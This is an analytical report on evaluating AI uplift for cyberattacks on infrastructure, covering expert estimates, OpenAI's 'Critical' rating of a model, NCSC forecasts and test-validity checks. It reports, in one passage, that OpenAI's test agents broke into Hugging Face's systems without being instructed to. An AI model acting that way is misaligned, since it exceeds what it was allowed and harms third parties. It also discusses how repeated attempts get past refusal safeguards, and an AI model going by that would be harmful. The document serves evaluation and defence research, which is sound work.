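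The experts worked in two groups, which came to different views. The table shows the average final estimates for four of the tasks, counting only the five experts who estimated all four.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| About 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
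| About 4 hours | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems that an isolated challenge leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the same test result on the four-hour task, Group A's estimates imply an uplift of 33 percentage points, about four times the 8 points implied by Group B's.

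The groups met separately, so discussion could not reconcile their estimates. On the four-hour task, discussion widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points, mainly because one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%.

Combining the groups, Murray and colleagues put the gang's chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that solves the whole benchmark. These ranges come from very few people, since only seven experts finished the exercise and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

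The researchers concluded that building more CTFs would not settle the disagreement and recommended uplift studies instead. Later evidence has weakened Group B's case, because models now complete long simulated intrusions and the agent in RAND's retest hardly needed a skilled user. But neither kind of test included active defenders, a complication Group B had reason to worry about.

### Estimating a whole attack

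In their later cyber models, Murray and colleagues extended the method to nine complete attacks, such as ransomware against a small business. The models use estimates of the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They did this for five levels of AI capability, then discussed their answers and estimated again. A scenario with ten factors required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, and the process could take months.

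Because of this cost, the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses and shows how uncertain the experts are. But the average can be misleading. Suppose eight experts think AI doubles the yearly loss and the ninth thinks it multiplies the loss by 100. The average is

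(8 × 2 + 100) / 9 = 12.9

which is far from what any of them believes. The human estimates had a similar shape, with a few very high values pulling the average above the middle half of the results.

The experts Claude invented mostly agreed with the human experts about the chances of success, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where Claude's figures were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the figures are multiplied together. If each of the three were half the human figure, the total would be an eighth of the human total. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of how much AI multiplied the risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

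Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of their figure for an attacker without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability. Experts far from the consensus should arguably have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were barely wider. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for locating disagreements, since a critic can change one assumption and see how much the result changes.

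### The two infrastructure scenarios

Two of the nine scenarios involve attacks on infrastructure, one on a small facility and the other on a large one. In both, a group at the second-highest of five skill levels moves from the office network to the industrial equipment and disrupts or sabotages the facility.

All the estimates of AI's effect in these scenarios come from Claude's invented experts. They based their estimates on scores from Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Neither benchmark covers operating a plant. The estimates are therefore a language model's opinion of what general hacking skill would mean for an industrial attack. They are much weaker evidence than the human estimates for ransomware, which were already very uncertain.

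For the large facility, the experts simulated by Claude judged that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. With such a model, the estimated number of groups attacking rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks rose less. This could be because AI would encourage groups to attack harder targets without removing all the bottlenecks. It could also be an accident of the simulated answers, in which a more capable model sometimes provided less uplift.

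The choice of scenarios also limits the results. Murray and colleagues excluded hobbyist attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic, and dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The models therefore can't show whether AI would let beginners attack a waterworks, or how much it adds to cyber risk overall. They also measure harm only in dollars, so a poisoned water supply would count only through its economic cost.

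### What "High" and "Critical" mean

AI companies typically set a level of capability or added harm in advance and decide which protections a model needs if it reaches that level. They rarely estimate a yearly loss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. Its two upper levels are "High" and "Critical".

OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on automation. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the threshold vague and objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. If so, a model could help attackers a lot and still fall below "High".

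A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- It can find previously unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

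Both conditions describe what a model can do by itself, without comparing it to a baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to uplift, because it describes the risk of large attacks, including on critical systems, in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the impact they can have. Google's threshold, unlike the two conditions, counts added harm, so Google and OpenAI could rate the same model differently even if they agreed on every test result.

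OpenAI may soon change its wording. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI first applied the "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company could not rule that level out. A company can be unable to rule out a level because its tests are too easy, but it needs positive results to say that a model meets the threshold.

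The strongest positive results came from assessments led by experts. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and wrote working exploits for both. This is much better evidence of hacking ability than a perfect score on old flaws. But the threshold's phrase "critical systems" can mislead readers interested in infrastructure, because the systems in OpenAI's evidence are ordinary computer software. Power stations also use operating systems, so such a flaw might help an intruder reach a plant, but the intruder would not learn from it how the plant works.

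AISI says its independent December test on Zero Energy supports the rating. The result best fits OpenAI's second condition, because the models took over a hardened network without human help, although nobody was defending the network.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Whether that failure contradicts the "Critical" rating depends on what "hardened" means. The word could describe a fully updated browser, a company network with strict access controls or a network that a security team monitors day and night. A model might defeat the first two and fail against the third, so the rating would be easier to interpret if OpenAI listed the defences present in each test.

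The rating doesn't mean that an attack on infrastructure is likely, that the model can control an industrial process, or that it makes a particular attacker more dangerous. It also doesn't describe what the public can get the model to do.

OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a limited group of users and trained the model to refuse more. In tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing 91.5% still leaves room for persistence. If every try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone making ten tries would get at least one answer with probability

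1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59

The refusal rate alone doesn't show that a determined attacker would get no help. However, an attacker's repeated attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A single answer may also be of little use in a long attack.

A model below the "Critical" threshold can also cause harm. During OpenAI's internal hacking tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model "Critical". The two conditions for that rating don't cover whether a model stays within its limits, which can matter as much as how well it hacks.

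### The UK's outlook to 2028

Company ratings describe models, while the NCSC forecasts how attackers will use them. The NCSC expresses likelihood in words tied to a fixed scale, on which "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "unlikely" 25% to 35%.

| NCSC judgement | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups' operations | Highly likely |
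| Attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028 | Likely |
| AI will fundamentally change hostile groups' goals | Unlikely |

The first and last judgements come from the NCSC's review of 2026, and Martin reports the one about ransomware. The judgement about old technology appears in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an article from RUSI, a British defence research institute. That judgement may matter most to industrial operators, because they keep equipment for a long time. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028.

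NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a press release from November 2026, states the warning more bluntly in its headline: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". A single attack on a hospital's records could make the ransomware forecast come true, because critical infrastructure includes hospitals and banks as well as power and water, and ransomware often affects only office computers. The forecast is therefore narrower than a prediction that AI will soon cause blackouts, which is how people could easily read the headline.

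The forecast also concerns the use of AI, which is different from uplift. Suppose gangs carry out 20 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure in two years, and each attack independently has a 10% chance of involving AI-powered software. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

which counts as "highly likely". On average, though, only two of the 20 attacks would involve AI, and the gangs might have carried out both without it. The NCSC's forecast can therefore be right even if AI adds no attacks at all.

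In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned separately and more urgently of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase is not on the NCSC's scale, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether the warning was too strong. Horne reasoned that AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a larger scale than before.

Officials and companies also disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Two months later, the agency's annual report said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. Martin notes that the report said this advantage depends on investment and good management. The two views are compatible if attackers benefit first and defenders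 catch up. OpenAI, which sells AI to defenders and so benefits if they act quickly, describes nearly the opposite order, with a brief "defender's window" before dangerous capabilities spread.

On 1 December, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security updates within hours. These statements describe a change in what models can do and include no estimate of how likely an attack is. The advice about exposure suits water utilities well, but updating within hours is unrealistic for many plants.

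### Acting before there is harm

Companies and governments that wait for clear evidence of harm may act too late. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmark between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company then began planning as if every new model could reach a "High" cybersecurity risk rating. This was a sensible use of a CTF score, even though the score was weak evidence of how the models would perform in real attacks, because safeguards take time to build and the next model was months away. Industrial operators need even more time to replace old equipment.

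*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues for less urgency because small-scale misuse will probably come before large-scale misuse, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it once it notices a problem. This argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but weaker for open models, which nobody can withdraw, and for states that get into infrastructure quietly and wait. Companies may also miss small-scale misuse, especially when an attacker spreads the work over several models.

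Acting early also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If officials present a test score as a forecast of blackouts and no blackouts follow, operators may pay less attention to the next warning.

An early response doesn't require a forecast that an attack is likely. The British government has announced a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Suppose that a major infrastructure attack would cost £5 billion, and that these programmes would reduce the loss by a fifth. Counting only that attack, the spending would pay for itself if the chance of the attack were above

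130 million / (0.2 × 5,000 million) = 13%

A range result can't establish whether the real chance of an attack is 1% or 30%, so the case for expensive programmes depends on other evidence or on other benefits, such as preventing ordinary crime. Cheaper measures need much less justification. Taking a water controller off the open internet might cost a utility a few thousand pounds, which would be worth spending to prevent £1 million of damage even if the chance of an attack were about 1%.

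## Checks a test needs before it supports a claim about infrastructure

A water utility can justify cheap precautions without knowing how much AI has raised the danger. But a claim that a particular model makes attacks on water or power systems more likely needs a test that measured the right ability under realistic conditions. Psychologists have worked for decades on the similar problem of telling whether a test measures what it is meant to, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly.

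### Construct and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures, and external validity if its results hold outside the test conditions. A score has a construct validity problem if the model copied the flag from a published solution. Even when the model solves the challenge itself, the score may have little external validity for a waterworks, which has operators, old equipment and a physical process.

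*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend an interpretation of a test score. An employer who selects workers with a block puzzle can check whether the scores predict good work by comparing them with the workers' later performance. When there is no trustworthy outcome to compare with, the tester has to rule out other explanations for the scores. In one of the paper's examples, students with higher scores on a test have sweatier palms when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, but ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores are unrelated to things like career aims.

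Evaluators can't check an AI's test scores by launching hundreds of attacks on working power stations, so they have to rule out other explanations for its success. The model may have remembered the answer, the test's designers may have deliberately included a way in, or an expert may have supplied the hardest part.

*The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack) argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating tests, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI benchmarks often lack evidence of validity too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% gave evidence of validity, 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out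 most of the hacking tests that companies and government institutes publish.

Bean and colleagues also warn about reusing whatever tasks are easily available. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so its scores can't predict how a model copes with large ones. CTFs have a similar bias, because organisers choose problems that people can solve during a competition, which excludes any that require months of learning how one plant behaves.

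A test can also measure something more general than its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, though they should agree more if both measure reasoning. The study excluded multi-step tasks, so it doesn't cover hacking agents, but the same comparison would be useful for industrial tests. If a test on substations ranked models exactly as ordinary programming tests do, it would probably be weak evidence of their knowledge of substations. Published industrial tests include too few named models to make this comparison.

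### Checks on the task

Evaluators should confirm from the log, or trace, that the model used the intended skill. Otherwise they may credit it with an attack it never carried out. Lowering every score by a fixed percentage can't replace this check, because the share of flags backed by neither a confirmed attack nor verified reasoning ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on another in the trace study by Milner and colleagues. The researchers propose recording how different models solved each challenge, which would help designers find and repair challenges that expose the flag.

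The tasks should also be new to the model, so that it can't succeed by recalling the answers. In the live-competition benchmark CTFusion, researchers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% when they removed those cases, according to He and colleagues. New tasks can also reveal differences between models that old tasks no longer show. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on flaws it could not have memorised, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

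Even a new task can closely resemble ones a model has trained on. Developers now use CTF platforms to train hacking agents as well as to test them, according to He and colleagues. A model that has practised on thousands of challenges may have learned the habits of challenge designers, such as always leaving a way in. Knowing those habits would help it solve an unseen challenge but would hardly help it attack a power station.

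For this reason some of the targets should contain real flaws that nobody planted. But with planted flaws, a tester knows that a solution exists when a model fails. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, for example, advertises scenarios with "known completion paths". On a range without a planted route, a model may fail simply because there is no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, became much more informative once GPT-6 Astra's success there showed that a way in existed.

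Real targets are also hard to grade by difficulty. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware, Irregular reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. This could be chance, or the labels may not match what models find difficult. Either way, solving one hard industrial task doesn't show that a model can do all the easier ones.

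### Checks on the setting

A result is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the model had at the start, including network access, hints, special tools and safeguards. The tester also needs to specify which safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work. The ordinary version, Sol, responded to 1.5% of requests. A version for approved defenders, without the system-level guardrails, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers for more advanced security work, responded to 95%.

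Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference, presumably because the model's own training caused most of the refusals. A tester who reports only that safeguards were "off" could mean either of two different conditions. These percentages measure willingness to respond, not the quality of the answers.

A test also needs active defenders, because an attack that works on an unwatched network may fail on a watched one. CISA sends human testers, known as a red team, to attack infrastructure organisations with their consent. At one organisation, the security team needed less than 20 minutes to isolate all three of the machines that were compromised first, forcing the testers to abandon their route, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The exercise then resumed on the assumption that an intruder was already inside, and the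 testers still found ways to reach privileged systems. A range that had no defenders and started the attacker inside the network would have shown only the second result.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised CTFs for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. More than a year later, AISI's ranges still had no such tools, and Zero Energy has only automatic protection. By contrast, Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to the model's actions and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. Irregular acknowledges that such simulations can't fully reproduce how real people or defences behave.

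To support a claim about infrastructure, a test must also include the physical process and its safety systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015) recommended basing cyber-range measures on the systems most critical to an organisation's mission. At a waterworks, this would mean counting an attack as successful only if customers lost safe water, not whenever a pump accepted a command. The simulation would need to include stored water, operators who can run the plant by hand and any independent shutdown system. *PLCBench* lacked most of these features, yet 45% of the runs that changed a relevant value still failed to produce the intended physical effect.

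Range designers also need to know what ordinary plants look like. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL, 2026) examined networks at US electricity projects during 2024 and 2025. It also analyses equipment and network data from elsewhere to find common weaknesses. Findings like these could help designers build ranges that resemble a typical utility.

### Checks on the comparison

To support a claim of uplift, a test needs a stated baseline. Otherwise, evaluators may credit a new model with help that attackers could already get from a search engine or a free model. Evaluators should also report results separately for attackers of different skill levels, since an average can hide a large gain for one group and none for another.

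Irregular proposes four groups of attackers: non-experts with minimal knowledge of the field, junior practitioners, expert operators and state teams. It expects AI to make new attacks possible for non-experts, speed up junior practitioners, let experts do more and help states operate on a larger scale. These expectations still need testing in trials with people.

The models also need a fair harness and budget, or a low score may reflect the test setup rather than a lack of ability. AISI said it might have slightly underestimated open models in its comparison with closed ones because it had not tuned the open models for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

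An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run with the same token budget. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 1% chance of success, 70 runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one success, provided that failures did not alert the defenders. A fair comparison would report success at equal cost as well as at equal token budgets.

Tests also tend to leave out how AI helps defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Such gains could offset a rise in attacks. If AI doubled the number of attacks on a group of utilities from 10 to 20 a year, but also helped defenders halve the chance that each succeeds, from 20% to 10%, the expected number of successes would stay at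 two. A test of attackers alone would show only an increase. Plants that can't change their systems quickly would benefit less than AISI did, so the defenders' gain also needs to be measured on industrial equipment.

### Checks on the inference

Evaluators should repeat each test and report the uncertainty, because models often succeed in one run and fail in the next. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval breaks down with few runs. For 12 successes in 12, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, the interval is

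(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this becomes

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384

or about 11% to 60%. If many evaluators each did ten runs and calculated an interval this way, roughly 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. A more cautious method, called Clopper–Pearson, produces the range of 7% to 65% given earlier for the Cooling Tower range. For 12 successes in 12, the Wilson interval is about 76% to 100%.

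Narrowing the interval is affordable. If the true success rate is near 30%, about 80 runs would reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points either way. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that price 80 runs would cost about $13,000 in model fees. Each run has to start from a clean copy of the network, because runs that share progress aren't independent. In RAND's retest, one model used progress that another had left behind.

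Both intervals describe what would happen if the same model attacked the same range again under the same conditions, so more runs on that range would not show how the model performs on other networks. For a claim about water utilities in general, the sample size is the number of different utilities the test represents, and 12 runs on one network count as a single observation. By the Wilson formula, one success on one network gives an interval from 21% to 100%. Even that interval assumes the network was chosen at random, and AISI did not choose Zero Energy at random. One run on each of 12 ranges, copied from randomly selected utilities, would provide much better evidence about utilities. The fees would be about the same, but building 12 ranges would cost far more.

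The last check is to compare predictions with later incidents. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress has already surprised AISI. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* described its new scenario tests as unsolved by every model tried, but GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench. Both cases concern test scores, and attackers' behavior is harder to predict.

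People can check the NCSC forecast of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure because it covers a fixed period of two years. The warning Martin reported, of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, is harder to check without a number or end date. To show that AI had caused a rise, researchers would need to predict something that should happen only if AI made a difference. For example, if AI mainly helps beginners, groups with no history of industrial attacks should improve faster than established state teams.

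A prediction can fail even when the test is sound, because incident records omit attacks and contain errors about who used AI. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the human sense of heat, and later trusted thermometers more than that sense. Incident counts could similarly serve as a rough first standard that better tests eventually improve on.

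### How the existing evidence does

The table uses the best published examples of each kind of evidence, so a typical example would do worse. "Partly" means the examples meet a check only for some tasks or in a limited form.

| Check | CTFs | Company ranges | Industrial tests | Trials with people | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log confirms the skill | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
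| Unseen tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Real flaws | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Starting conditions stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Active defenders | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Physical process and safety systems | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Named baseline | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Attackers separated by skill | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
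| Fair harness and budget | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not applicable |
| Defenders' gains counted | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Repeat runs and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Predictions checked against incidents | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |

Recorded attacks are the only evidence that involves real defenders and complete plants, but they have no baseline showing what the attackers could have done without AI. Trials with people include that baseline, but no published trial has used a plant. Combining the two kinds of evidence still doesn't show how much AI helps people attack a plant, because it may help more or less there than on an office network. The table leaves out expert estimates because experts start from these results and use judgement where evidence is missing.

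### What better tests would cost

Active defenders make a test more expensive and harder to repeat. Sperisen and colleagues note that the result also depends on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a tired night shift might lose to a specialist team, so a single success rate would mean little. Evaluators could test against a weak team and a strong one and report the results separately.

A cheaper first step is to record when the model triggers alerts on an undefended range. The evaluator could then work out how many runs would have ended if a team had responded within 20 minutes, or within eight hours. This would miss how an attacker adapts after losing access, which the CISA exercise shows can matter, but readers would still learn more than from a test that ignores alerts.

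Testers cannot freely attack a live plant, because a mistake could interrupt a service or injure someone. Forescout's laboratory experiment left a controller permanently unusable. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team test that an infrastructure organisation requested on its live network, and CISA coordinated publication with the organisation. A similar arrangement could let an AI agent attack a consenting utility's office systems, then continue on a simulated copy of the plant. Over a decade ago, MIT Lincoln Laboratory called for more work on joining live and simulated exercises.

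Publishing a complete account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, and evaluators handle this risk in different ways. Irregular publishes its method but keeps its scenarios private, which also keeps the answers out of future models' training data. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the maintainers of the affected software. CISA publishes its red teams' techniques so that other organisations can defend against them, but people rather than new AI models devised those attacks.

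An evaluator can publish the details needed for most of these checks without helping an attacker much, including the starting access, hints, safeguards, number of runs, budget, baseline and definition of success. The main exception is confirming that a model used the intended skill, because the log may contain the whole attack. An independent reviewer could read the log in confidence and publish only a verdict. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to trust a company testing its own product.

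### How much evidence a decision needs

Requiring a test to pass every check before anyone acts on it could delay action until it is too late. AISI and its partner spent five months on Zero Energy, which AISI estimates is long enough for the length of cyber task that models can complete to double. Evaluators who waited for a defended copy of a whole power station might publish results only after attackers had stopped using the models tested. The NCSC acted on a test with no security team and no plant, telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports.

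The NCSC's advice is reasonable, because better security is useful even if the test exaggerates the danger. The evidence a decision requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. A company deciding whether to start building stronger safeguards can rely on results from an undefended range, since a false alarm would mainly waste some work. But a government that tells the public AI has doubled the chance of a blackout needs evidence on the baseline, the defenders and the physical process. Bean and colleagues likewise don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they recommend explaining the ones it skips.

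The most important checks also depend on whether the claim is that a model is dangerous or safe. Success under easy conditions is weaker evidence of danger, but if a well-equipped model repeatedly fails even on a small, undefended network with a planted flaw, it is unlikely to take over a well-defended one by itself. A claim of safety therefore requires a fair harness, a large budget and enough runs, while realistic defenders matter less. These checks are especially important before a company releases an open-weight model, because it can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a better harness.
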